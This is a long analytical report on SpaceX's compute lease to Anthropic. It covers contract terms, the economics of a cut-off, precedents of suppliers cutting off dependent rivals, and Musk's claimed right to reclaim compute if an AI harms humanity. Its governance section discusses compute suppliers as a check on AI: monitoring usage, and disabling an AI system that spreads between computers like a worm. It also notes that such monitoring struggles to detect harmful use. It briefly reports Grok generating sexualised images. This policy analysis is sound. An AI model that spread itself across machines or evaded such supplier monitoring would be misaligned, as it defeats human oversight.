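SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter, nearly four times what Anthropic paid it. Gerut cites forecasts that this spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that SpaceX will owe $350 billion by 2029. Lenders will want to know how secure Anthropic's payments are. Musk has argued that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out AI chips because it also has rockets and Starlink. That is true, but Anthropic paid SpaceX nearly three times as much in the third quarter as the whole rocket business took in.

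### Google's deal and the price of a new tenant

Google became SpaceX's second big computing customer a month after Anthropic. Under the contract of 5 June, as Cape Fear Advisors quotes it, Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, which would total $30.4 billion over the full term. The Next Web reported that Google called this "bridge capacity" for its Gemini Enterprise business, which suggests Google, like Anthropic, intends to rent only until it has enough machines of its own.

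Investors cannot count on SpaceX receiving the full headline value of either its Anthropic or its Google deal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales, while the headline figures for Anthropic and Google add up to about $75 billion. SpaceX presumably counted only payments its customers could not cancel. Its third-quarter report describes cloud contracts in general as three-year agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

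Google's contract is the best public evidence of what another tenant might pay for Anthropic's machines. Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, while Anthropic paid about $3,800 under the June terms. Hardware must explain part of the difference, since Colossus 1 contains many older chips and Google's price also covers other processors and memory. But SpaceX agreed to Anthropic's price when it had a half-used data centre to fill, and Google arrived when the shortage was obvious. If half of the difference reflects a higher market price, SpaceX could have rented out Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs in the summer for about $2 billion a month instead of $1.25 billion.

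### What SpaceX would have lost by ending the lease

When Musk made his promise, the earliest lawful exit from the deal was around the beginning of November 2026. Leaving then would have ended 31 monthly payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion each, from November 2026 to May 2029, for a total of $38.75 billion.

SpaceX would not have lost all of this, because it could have rented the machines to someone else. If they stood idle for *m* months and a new tenant then paid *r* billion dollars a month until May 2029, SpaceX's loss in billions would be

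38.75 − *r* × (31 − *m*).

| New monthly rent | No idle months | 3 idle months | 6 idle months | 12 idle months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75bn | lose $15.5bn | lose $17.75bn | lose $20bn | lose $24.5bn |
| $1.00bn | lose $7.75bn | lose $10.75bn | lose $13.75bn | lose $19.75bn |
| $1.25bn | no change | lose $3.75bn | lose $7.5bn | lose $15bn |
| $1.50bn | gain $7.75bn | gain $3.25bn | lose $1.25bn | lose $10.25bn |
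| $2.00bn | gain $23.25bn | gain $17.25bn | gain $11.25bn | lose $0.75bn |

The table leaves out the electricity SpaceX would save while the machines were off, which would probably be a few per cent of the rent at most. It also assumes that Anthropic would have stayed until May 2029. Anthropic could leave on the same notice as SpaceX, so the expected loss was smaller than the table shows.

The machines might not have stood idle for long, because SpaceX could have looked for a new customer during the 90 days' notice, while Anthropic was still paying. Anthropic signed in May and was due to pay the full rent from July, and Google signed in June and was due to pay in full from October. Those gaps of two to four months are about as long as the notice period, and some of that time was spent bringing the capacity into service.

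If $2 billion a month was a realistic price, an exit in November would have made SpaceX billions of dollars richer. This weakens Chkaiban's argument that SpaceX would be left with idle GPUs. Even so, SpaceX might not have evicted Anthropic, because it could have asked for the higher price first. Anthropic had more reason than anyone else to pay it, since it was already running its service on the machines. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay 2.48 times the June rate once SpaceX has delivered all the machines, but that price also covers more capacity. Neither company has published the new number of chips, so any rise in the price per chip is unknown.

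An immediate shut-off on 9 July would have been much worse for SpaceX than ending the contract with notice. SpaceX would have lost another 115 days of rent, about $4.7 billion, and had no notice period in which to find a replacement. It would also have faced a claim for damages and alarmed Google, which had signed five weeks earlier and had not yet begun to pay in full.

SpaceX has more to lose under the October terms. If both agreements ended at the end of June 2027, it would give up 23 payments of $3.1 billion before May 2029, or $71.3 billion. Each month the machines sat idle would cost it more than its operating income for the third quarter. Anthropic would also be harder to replace, because perhaps half a dozen companies in the world could pay $37 billion a year, and one of them is OpenAI, whose leaders Musk has sued. SpaceX would probably have to divide the machines among several customers,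 some of whom would have trouble borrowing the money.

SpaceX does not need a long tenancy to recover what it spent on the site. Morningstar cites an earlier draft of the S-1, reviewed by PitchBook, which put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar concludes that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in under a month. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which cost far more than the building and its power supply. At roughly $30,000 each, 325,000 GPUs would cost nearly $10 billion, or eight months of the original rent. The total payback time would then be eight or nine months, which is still quick for a data centre. If Anthropic left soon after that, SpaceX would have recovered the cost of the machines but would lose the profits it had been expecting.

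### The chips SpaceX wants for Grok

SpaceX could also keep the computers for itself. In the S-1 passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX describes renting to Anthropic alongside its own AI work, "such as Grok 5", which was then in training at Colossus 2. Musk warned in May that SpaceX might need the computers back. It would probably want Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 first, since the chips there suit training better.

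Musk still wants to win. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays The Information's account of a meeting in August, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. According to five unnamed insiders, Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI company had "fallen behind", while Tesla and SpaceX dominated their industries. He bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and, above all, Anthropic.

In the same month, Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) and a longer report by 凤凰网 appeared in late November, after the New York Times had seen internal messages. Musk posted figures in the chat showing how far behind the company was. He made some engineers justify their use of expensive GPUs there every week, and warned that anyone who wasted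 them while the company was losing could be fired. He called such waste a betrayal of the team.

The name was presumably meant to sting, but it also describes a sensible policy. If a chip can earn thousands of dollars a month from a tenant, an engineer who leaves it idle costs the company that much. The New York Times reported that Musk told employees SpaceX would do better to rent capacity to competitors than to use all of it for its own AI products. He was unhappy about this, but in practice he followed the policy. Between August and October, SpaceX rented Anthropic more machines and gave up its right to reclaim them until 2027.

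SpaceX then laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for generating pictures and video, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported in November. 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工* adds that a few staff remain to keep the tool running and that SpaceX was moving resources to AI coding tools and to Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks for users. Udinmwen connects the cuts with the rental business. But if the resources went to other SpaceX products, the layoffs suggest a shortage of chips for SpaceX's own work more than a loss of interest in that work, and it might well want back some of the machines it rents out.

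SpaceX can also buy more chips. 凤凰网 reports that Musk says SpaceX has added more than a million AI chips, and that in November the company announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. New sites are slow to build, which gives SpaceX a reason to take back the machines Anthropic rents in Memphis in the meantime. But Anthropic's rent helps pay for the new sites, so taking back the old chips would leave SpaceX with less money to buy better ones.

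### SpaceX products that run on Claude

SpaceX is also Anthropic's customer. Grok Bot, one of the two products that SpaceX favoured over Grok Imagine, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Cursor lets programmers choose among several companies' models, including Claude. OpenAI has withdrawn from Cursor, which makes Claude harder to replace there.

Anthropic could therefore retaliate against a cut-off within minutes by refusing to supply Claude. It might have to reduce the supply even if it did not want revenge. With perhaps a third of its computing capacity gone, it would be turning customers away and would have little reason to reserve capacity for the company that had caused the shortage. Programmers who wanted Claude could leave Cursor for Claude Code.

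This gives Anthropic something like one of Williamson's hostages, since SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor and would damage it by attacking Anthropic. The hostage is worth much less than $60 billion, because without Claude, Cursor would still have its software, its customers' habits and SpaceX's own models, and Grok 4.5 had nearly matched Fable at programming in July. Grok Bot could switch to Grok, though SpaceX presumably chose a competitor's model because its own was not as good for the job. Neither company has published how much SpaceX spends on Claude, but the sum is unlikely to come near the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic pays in rent, so the rent restrains SpaceX more.

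### When a cut-off would pay

If SpaceX took the machines back for its own products, it would have to earn more from them than the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic pays. Everything else in SpaceX's AI division, including X's advertising and six weeks of Cursor, brought in about $2.5 billion in the whole third quarter. Grok would have to become a far larger business before the switch made sense on current income. Musk might do it anyway if he thought that one more large training run would put Grok ahead, because the leading model could earn much more than the rent. That would be unlikely to work, since Grok was at least eight points behind Anthropic's best model in the autumn results.

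Winning Anthropic's customers would not make up the difference either. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a cut-off cost Anthropic a third of its sales and a quarter of that business went to Grok, SpaceX would gain about $470 million a month, 15% of the rent Anthropic pays. A quarter is a generous guess, because OpenAI has a stronger model than Grok. SpaceX would also need some of the reclaimed chips to serve the new customers, so it could not rent those out.

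The most plausible commercial reason for SpaceX to cut Anthropic off is a better-paying customer. SpaceX could find one most easily during a shortage of computing power, so ending the lease would cost it least when the loss would harm Anthropic most. In a glut, SpaceX would be left with idle machines and Anthropic could take its time moving elsewhere. But a shortage would also make Anthropic willing to pay more to stay, so SpaceX would more likely raise the price than end the lease. Ending it would make sense if Anthropic could not match the new customer's offer, or if SpaceX wanted only the newest chips and ended one of the two agreements.

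Investors would react to the loss of Anthropic at once. SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its August results, when the AI division was still losing money, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. They rose about 8% the day after it reported a profit in October. But investors could do little to stop Musk. He had about 82% of the votes according to the June prospectus, enough to choose the whole board, so he could end the lease even against the company's financial interest. As its largest shareholder, he would bear much of the cost himself.

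Musk will have less financial reason to keep his promise once Anthropic is ready to leave. If Anthropic gives notice in 2027, cutting it off would lose SpaceX only about three months of rent, roughly $9 billion at the full rate, and a new tenant may already be waiting. Anthropic should need the machines less by then, but if its other suppliers are late, it might have to ask SpaceX for a few more months, and Musk could set the price.

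## How Musk and other suppliers have treated dependent rivals

If Anthropic has to ask SpaceX for a few more months of computing power in 2027, Musk's past dealings are the best available guide to how he would answer. The precedents he cited in his July post all come from his own companies and make him look good. He left out several cases in which people who already relied on him had annoyed him.

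### Tesla's patents

Musk announced in *All Our Patent Are Belong To You* (June 2014) that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its technology "in good faith". His reasons were partly commercial. Electric cars made up far less than 1% of the big carmakers' sales, so he thought Tesla's real competition was petrol cars and that sharing technology would help every electric carmaker. He predicted that opening the patents would "strengthen rather than diminish" Tesla's position.

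Musk's phrase "open sourced" overstates what Tesla offered. An open-source licence gives people permission to use something. Under the formal terms Tesla later published, it grants no licence and only promises not to sue companies that meet its conditions. A company loses this protection if it enforces any patent or other intellectual property against Tesla, challenges a Tesla patent, sells a knock-off of a Tesla product, or enforces a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology. A carmaker that built on Tesla's patents would therefore have to give up suing Tesla over the carmaker's own inventions, which is a major concession for a company with many patents.

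James Love, a patent attorney, told Fortune (2014) the day after the announcement that the words "good faith" left Tesla some room. Musk dismissed such doubts at the Detroit motor show early the next year. He said there was no licensing process and "You just use them", according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk Clarifies That Tesla's Patents Really Are Free* (2015).

Tesla later used the good-faith condition. Wang (2025) writes in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation* that Cap-XX, an Australian supercapacitor maker, sued Maxwell Technologies in 2019, shortly after Tesla bought Maxwell. In 2023 Tesla sued Cap-XX for patent infringement, arguing that Cap-XX had broken the condition by suing first. The written terms allow this, so Tesla kept its pledge, but anyone who had relied on Musk's looser version would not have expected such a suit.

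Wang also measured the pledge's effects, using patent data from 2009 to 2019. Other companies' later inventions became more similar to Tesla's, but Wang found no significant rise in inventions that built on Tesla's work, possibly because the condition put people off. Tesla's own patenting rose by more than 130% while its rate of invention hardly changed, which suggests it was protecting the same inventions in more countries. Rivals gained less than Musk's post implies, though Tesla probably gained what he had predicted.

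No carmaker depended on Tesla's patents in 2014, so the episode shows little about how Musk treats companies that depend on him, but it does show how he can make a promise binding. Tesla's published pledge is irrevocable, applies to whoever later owns the patents, and defines "good faith". *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law-journal note, had argued that the original pledge was probably not an enforceable contract, and pointed out that it did not define the term. SpaceX has published no comparable document that defines "badly".

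### The Superchargers

Tesla opened its first Superchargers in 2012 and, in the United States, reserved them for its own cars for about ten years. Electrek doubts that Tesla ever intended the network as a barrier to competitors, but says it helped sell Teslas and made it hard for owners to switch to another brand.

In February 2023 the US government announced that Tesla would open 7,500 charging points to other cars by the end of 2024. Perhaps 3,500 would be Superchargers, and the rest slower chargers at places such as hotels. Tesla then ran 61% of the country's fast chargers, and the next-largest network less than 13%, according to E&E News' *Tesla opens its EV charging network to the masses*. Opening the network also helped Tesla qualify for a share of $7.5 billion in federal money, Fortune (2023) reported that June, when General Motors joined Ford in signing up.

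Tesla had other commercial reasons. The investment bank Piper Sandler forecast more than $3 billion in charging revenue from drivers of other makes by 2030. NBC Washington's *Tesla stands to earn billions of dollars a year* cites a forecast of $6 billion to $12 billion a year. Tesla's plug became the North American standard, so other carmakers now design their cars around it. The main losers were Tesla owners, who complained that the stations were already crowded.

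Opening the Supercharger network helped Tesla's rivals and earned Tesla money, much as the Colossus lease helps Anthropic and earns SpaceX money, but it also made those rivals dependent on Tesla. At the end of April 2024, two months after Ford drivers had gained access, Musk dismissed almost the entire Supercharger team of about 500 people. Other carmakers were still waiting for access and had no warning. Tesla rehired some of the staff, nobody lost access, and General Motors drivers gained it in September. Musk had no quarrel with these companies, but his abrupt decision about his own staff left their plans in doubt for months.

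### Launching competitors' satellites

OneWeb, a satellite internet company based in London, competes with SpaceX's Starlink. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, OneWeb lost access to the Russian rockets it had been using and to 36 satellites stranded at the launch site. Few other rockets were available. Less than three weeks later, OneWeb announced an agreement with SpaceX, which launched the first batch of satellites that December. SpaceX could have delayed a competitor for a year or more by being unhelpful, so its decision to help is the best evidence for Musk's account of himself.

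The terms are harder to judge because neither company has published them. SpaceX raised its list price for a Falcon 9 launch from $62 million to $67 million that same month, citing inflation, but the increase applied to customers generally. "No increase in price" can therefore only mean that competitors pay the same as other customers, which outsiders cannot check. In June 2022 SpaceX and OneWeb told the US communications regulator that they had settled a long dispute over radio frequencies. If OneWeb made concessions in that settlement in exchange for its launches, the terms would look less fair, but no public document shows that it did.

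Amazon needed SpaceX less. In 2022 it had ordered up to 83 launches for its own satellite internet network from three other companies and none from SpaceX. A pension fund that held Amazon shares sued the company's directors for leaving SpaceX out. The other companies' new rockets ran late, and regulators required Amazon to have half of its roughly 3,200 satellites in orbit by July 2026. In December 2023 Amazon bought three Falcon 9 launches from SpaceX for a price that is also secret, and SpaceX flew all three between July and October 2025.

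A launch customer depends on SpaceX only until its satellites are in orbit, but Anthropic depends on it whenever its customers use SpaceX's machines. SpaceX would therefore have many more chances to cut Anthropic off.

### Critics on X

Musk's claim that even his worst enemies can attack him on X is broadly true, since they do so daily and few lose their accounts. The main exception involved a promise similar to the one he made to Anthropic.

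In early November 2022, days after buying Twitter (now X), Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech extended to not banning an account that tracked his private jet, although he considered it a danger to his safety. Twitter suspended the account on 14 December and introduced a rule against sharing people's live locations. Musk said a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son. On 15 December, Twitter suspended several journalists who had covered the story, including reporters for CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and Musk accused them of endangering his family. He restored most of their accounts within two days, after users voted in a poll to reinstate them.

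Musk changed his mind for a reason a parent might sympathise with. But he had already acknowledged the danger when he made the promise, and he broke the promise without notice once the danger felt closer.

X has also sued critics. In 2023 it took the Center for Countering Digital Hate to court, a campaign group that had published research about hate speech on the site. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

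### Twitter's app makers and Substack

For years, some people read Twitter through apps made by other companies, including Twitterrific, which was older than Twitter's own app. On 12 January 2023, Twitterrific, Tweetbot and several others stopped working, and Twitter gave their makers no warning or explanation. Five days later, Twitter said it was enforcing "long-standing" rules, without saying which. On 19 January, it changed its developer agreement to ban substitutes for its own apps.

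The two small companies behind Twitterrific and Tweetbot lost those apps for good and had to ask subscribers to forgo refunds that the companies could hardly afford. Twitter had a commercial motive, since people who used other apps generally did not see its advertisements, and it was free to change its terms. Even so, it hurt the app makers badly, which is inconsistent with the style Musk claimed in July 2026.

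Writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, found many of their readers through Twitter. In April 2023, a day or two after Substack announced a feature that resembled Twitter, users discovered that they could not like, reply to or repost tweets containing Substack links. Musk denied that Twitter had blocked the links and accused Substack of downloading large amounts of Twitter's data to build a copy. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, denied the accusation. Twitter lifted the restrictions within days. Musk's claim about the data remains unproven, but the timing suggests that Substack's new feature was at least part of the reason for the restrictions.

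### Starlink in Ukraine and the Dragon spacecraft

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink soon after the Russian invasion. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection. In a biography of Musk published a year later, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

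A more damaging account came from Reuters, which reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counterattack in late September 2022. Reuters said at least a hundred terminals went dark and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In March 2025, Musk had publicly promised that Starlink would never turn off Ukraine's terminals, however much he disagreed with the country's policy, or use them as a bargaining chip. If Reuters was right, he had already ordered such a shutdown before making that promise. The promise was also firmer than the one he made to Anthropic, which included the qualifier "badly".

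When Musk fell out with President Trump in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered on X that SpaceX would immediately begin to decommission its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle then regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. That evening a little-known user advised him to cool off for a couple of days, and he agreed and withdrew the threat.

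NASA was a paying customer under contract, and SpaceX would have lost a great deal of money by carrying out the threat. Musk made it anyway, which supports Munster's doubt about relying on him to follow his interests. He quickly withdrew it, which supports Chkaiban's view that those interests prevail in the end. A quick reversal would help less with a data centre than with a spacecraft programme, because switching off Colossus for even one evening would cause an outage for Anthropic's customers.

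### What AI companies do to each other

Anthropic has itself cut off dependent competitors, with much less notice than it would get from SpaceX. Windsurf, a small company that made an AI coding tool, relied heavily on Claude because its users preferred that model. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. Windsurf had to find other suppliers of Claude quickly and steer users to Google's model. Anthropic restored the service after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf.

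In the summer of 2025 Anthropic also ended OpenAI's own access to Claude, except for safety tests and comparisons, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. It similarly restricted access for xAI's engineers, which Musk complained about in January 2026, according to 新智元. xAI's staff had reportedly been using Claude through Cursor, and Anthropic is not known to have given them advance notice. Anthropic has since changed course, and SpaceX now pays to run one of its own products on Claude.

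OpenAI gave more warning when it withdrew from Cursor. On 28 August 2026, shortly after SpaceX finished buying Cursor, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later. That was the longest notice the contract allowed, and Cursor could choose an earlier date, as Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* noted. A change-of-ownership clause gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

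The notice was less generous than it looks, because OpenAI also refused to supply future models. It released GPT-6 Astra six days later, so Cursor had less than a week's warning that it would not get the model programmers most wanted. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that Cursor's users could still connect to supported OpenAI models with their own accounts.

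OpenAI's stated reason for leaving affects how far Anthropic can rely on its contracts with SpaceX. OpenAI wrote that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, "alongside many others", after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI had other reasons to leave, since it is in litigation with Musk and sells a competitor to Cursor. But an admission under oath is better evidence than a rival's complaint, and landlords and suppliers did sue Twitter over unpaid bills after the takeover.

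### What the cases can show

| Case | Who depended on whom | Paying? | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's patents, 2014 | Nobody at the time | No | None needed | Opened, with conditions |
| Superchargers, 2023 | Other carmakers on Tesla | Yes | None needed | Opened; most of the team dismissed in 2024 |
| Launches, 2022–2025 | OneWeb heavily and Amazon partly on SpaceX | Yes | None needed | SpaceX flew the satellites |
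| Journalists, December 2022 | Users on Twitter | No | None | Suspended; most restored within days |
| Twitter apps, January 2023 | App makers on Twitter | Little or nothing | None | Permanent cut-off |
| Substack links, April 2023 | Newsletter writers on Twitter | No | None | Restricted for a few days |
| Starlink, September 2022 | Ukraine's forces on SpaceX | Partly | None | Request refused near Crimea; shutdown elsewhere disputed |
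| Dragon, June 2025 | NASA on SpaceX | Yes | None | Threat withdrawn the same day |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Windsurf on Anthropic | Yes | Under five days | Mostly cut off, later restored |
| xAI's engineers, January 2026 | xAI on Anthropic | Yes | None known | Cut off; SpaceX has since become a customer |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Cursor on OpenAI | Yes | 76 days | Old models until November, no new ones |

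This table can't show how often suppliers treat dependent rivals badly. Musk picked his examples because they went well, and the others made the news because they went badly. The table also omits the many customers SpaceX and Tesla have served without incident. The stakes varied enormously, and none of Musk's cases involved a cut-off that put anywhere near as much money at risk as Anthropic's rent.

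The Twitter apps are enough to disprove the claim that Musk never cuts off dependent companies in a way that hurts them badly. But in all of these cases, no company that was paying Musk for a service under contract is known to have lost it, and those who did lose access were mostly paying little or nothing. Anthropic's position is reassuring because it pays rent, which makes it much more like OneWeb than Tweetbot.

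Musk also compares fairly well with other AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both withdrawn their models from paying customers because of who owned those customers or whom they competed with. Musk has not done this to Anthropic. But Anthropic would need longer to replace a data centre than a programming tool needs to switch to another company's model, which it can do within days if its users will accept the new one.

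### Musk and Anthropic since July

Musk has continued to mock Anthropic while renting it more machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported on 11 November that he had sarcastically suggested the company could create the superintelligence it fears. The joke repeats an old criticism of Anthropic, which has always argued that such systems may be dangerous and that careful developers should be the ones to build them. Musk did not retract his praise of its models.

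*Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that Musk privately told staff to care most about how much each chip earns and less about benchmark scores. Musk added that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

By early December, no notice or threat to end the supply had become public. SpaceX could have given notice in August, a few weeks after Musk's promise, but instead agreed to supply more capacity. This is only modest evidence of good faith, because Anthropic pays well. The lack of a notice since then is weaker evidence, because the amended contracts ordinarily don't allow one before January 2027. A secret notice is unlikely, because Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public and would have had to warn investors that it was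 losing its largest supplier of computing power.

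## The reserved right to take the computers back

Within a day of announcing the lease, Musk offered compute to AI companies that worked to make their models good for humanity. In the same post, which Willison quotes, he said SpaceX had the right to take the compute back if "their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

"Their" refers to AI companies in general, so Musk seems to have announced a policy for every tenant, which would now include Google. The condition is about what the AI does, so it does not clearly cover a person who misuses a model or a developer that behaves badly. Taken literally, it also requires harm that is already happening, but a supplier trying to prevent a disaster would have to act on a risk.

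### Whether the right exists

The companies had signed their agreements on 3 May, so Musk could not add a term by posting about it a few days later. Euronews (2026) noted that Musk's condition was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract. Roytburg called it a "kill-switch clause" but was also unsure whether the contract contained it. NDTV reported an alleged "Humanity Clause", but the wording it gave was Musk's.

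No known public filing confirms the right. The passage about Anthropic in SpaceX's May S-1, as Willison quotes it, mentions only one way to end the deal, which is 90 days' notice. Anthropic's S-1 calls the initial periods of the current agreements "non-cancelable", according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is some evidence against a right that Musk could use at his own discretion. But lawyers often use the word to rule out only cancellation without cause, and such a contract can still let the supplier leave after a serious breach. SpaceX might also have left routine rules about misuse out of the short summary in its S-1.

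A term that let a competitor switch off a third of Anthropic's capacity whenever he judged Claude harmful would be unusual. Investors would want to know about it, and both companies would have had good legal reasons to disclose it. Anthropic is not known to have commented on Musk's condition. It had little to gain by commenting, since confirming the condition would worry customers and denying it might annoy SpaceX.

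Musk was most likely describing one way SpaceX could use its ordinary right to end the agreement on notice. SpaceX can give notice for any reason, including harm to humanity. If that is all he meant, SpaceX weakened the right in October by agreeing to longer initial periods. Without a separate term or a government order, it could not lawfully switch off any of the machines before the spring of 2027, even if Claude became dangerous.

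### What the July promise changes

The condition probably still stands, although Musk did not mention it in July. Read alone, his promise would override it, because he said he would "never" hurt Anthropic badly, and taking back a whole data centre would do that. But he was answering a claim that he could destroy a competitor, and a promise not to do so is hardly a promise to keep supplying computing power to a dangerous AI. Lawyers also usually assume that a specific exception survives a later general statement.

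The promise should still limit how Musk uses his right to take the computers back. If the alleged harm were slow or disputed, he could warn Anthropic and give it time to respond or move its work elsewhere, so cutting it off immediately would break his word. In a real emergency, people could die during a warning period. But Musk would decide which situation he was in, so the promise reliably protects Anthropic only against cut-offs that he would admit were for commercial reasons.

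### How large cloud companies deal with misuse

The big cloud companies also reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse their machines. Their acceptable-use policies list what counts as misuse. Amazon's, for example, bans fraud, child sexual exploitation, breaking into computer systems, and encouraging violence, terrorism or "other serious harm". The last phrase is vague too, but the rest of the list gives customers some idea of what Amazon means.

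The table compares Musk's post with the companies' standard terms, as published in recent years. Anthropic negotiated its own contracts with these suppliers, and those may differ from the standard terms.

| | Ground for suspension | Warning | How much the supplier can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Breach of its terms, or a security or legal risk | Can suspend as soon as it notifies the customer | All or part |
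| Google | Breach of its acceptable-use policy | 24 hours to correct the breach; none in some urgent cases | All or part, until the customer corrects the breach |
| Microsoft | Breach of its acceptable-use policy or other terms | Advance notice unless the matter is urgent | The smallest part necessary |
| Musk's May post | "Actions that harm humanity" | Not stated | "The compute" |

In every case the supplier decides, and it can act before any outsider has examined the evidence. A customer who disagrees has to persuade the supplier or take legal action. Musk's condition also makes the supplier the judge, but it differs in having no list of prohibited acts, no chance to correct the problem and no smaller penalty.

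Amazon's treatment of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, shows that going to court may help little. On 10 January 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler with about a day's warning. It had sent the company 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, claiming among other things that Amazon wanted to help Twitter, Parler's rival and a larger Amazon customer. A federal judge found little evidence for this and refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month.

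Microsoft acted more narrowly in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data, found support for parts of the report, and disabled some of the storage and AI services. The rest of the Israeli defence ministry's services kept running, which shows that a supplier can act on a disputed case of misuse without switching everything off.

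### The case for suppliers as a check

Some researchers want compute suppliers to have more of this power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A large data centre is hard to hide, its chips can be counted, and its owner can refuse access, whereas an algorithm or a data set can be copied and hidden. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is building powerful systems, steer resources towards beneficial work, and enforce rules.

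Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, apply this argument to the companies that rent out the computers. Regulators mostly rely on what AI developers report about themselves, and developers have reasons to hide problems, but suppliers have their own records. Heim and colleagues propose that suppliers protect models from theft, keep records of large customers' use, and verify customers' identities and some of their activities. In some cases suppliers would also enforce the rules, for example by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling an AI system that spread between computers like a worm.

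Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines have to check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks have to keep records and block illicit payments. The AI scheme would affect fewer customers, since few developers need enough compute to build the most powerful systems.

In all these examples, a public authority writes the rule and the company carries it out. Heim and colleagues' case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the government to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Musk's condition resembles the enforcement part of the proposal without the public rules, so the paper supports giving suppliers a role like the one he claims, but not his version of it.

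Harmful use would also be difficult to detect. In the technical part of their paper, Heim and colleagues think a supplier can probably tell from billing and hardware data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it is using. The supplier cannot currently check finer details, such as what data went into training, without access to the customer's code and data. Billing and hardware data would make it fairly easy to detect a huge unreported training run, but would not help much with Claude in Memphis, where harmful and harmless conversations would use nearly the same amount of electricity.

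Later work suggests that this difficulty is growing. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. Rules based on the size of a training run therefore miss part of what makes a model dangerous. When an AI needs many chips to do harm, a supplier of inference can stop it by taking the chips away. This gives the supplier more influence, but it still has trouble recognising the harm.

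### A competitor as judge

SpaceX would also be judging a rival. If it took the machines back, it could use them for Grok or rent them to someone else, as 凤凰网 pointed out in November. That gives it a reason to be strict with Anthropic that it doesn't have with itself. Musk has named nobody who could take compute away from Grok, although Euronews reports that in early 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, along with images of minors, and that regulators on three continents opened investigations.

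Most large suppliers have a similar conflict of interest. Forlini reports that Anthropic's S-1 warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its business that could help them compete with it. The records that Heim and colleagues want suppliers to keep could provide that insight. Heim and colleagues briefly discuss the competition problem and expect their scheme to make it only slightly worse, because it would apply to few companies. That expectation is reasonable if suppliers enforce public rules, but much less so if they enforce their own.

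Musk could interpret the words "harm humanity" very broadly. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what they meant, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. NDTV thought they might cover answers that Musk considered "woke" or biased. An AI that was "misanthropic and evil", as he had called Anthropic's in February, could already have met the condition. His views on AI in general have also changed. Andrew Moore, the former Google executive, told Roytburg that he remembered Musk as one of the loudest voices warning that AI threatened the human race, whereas Musk now predicts a world of abundance.

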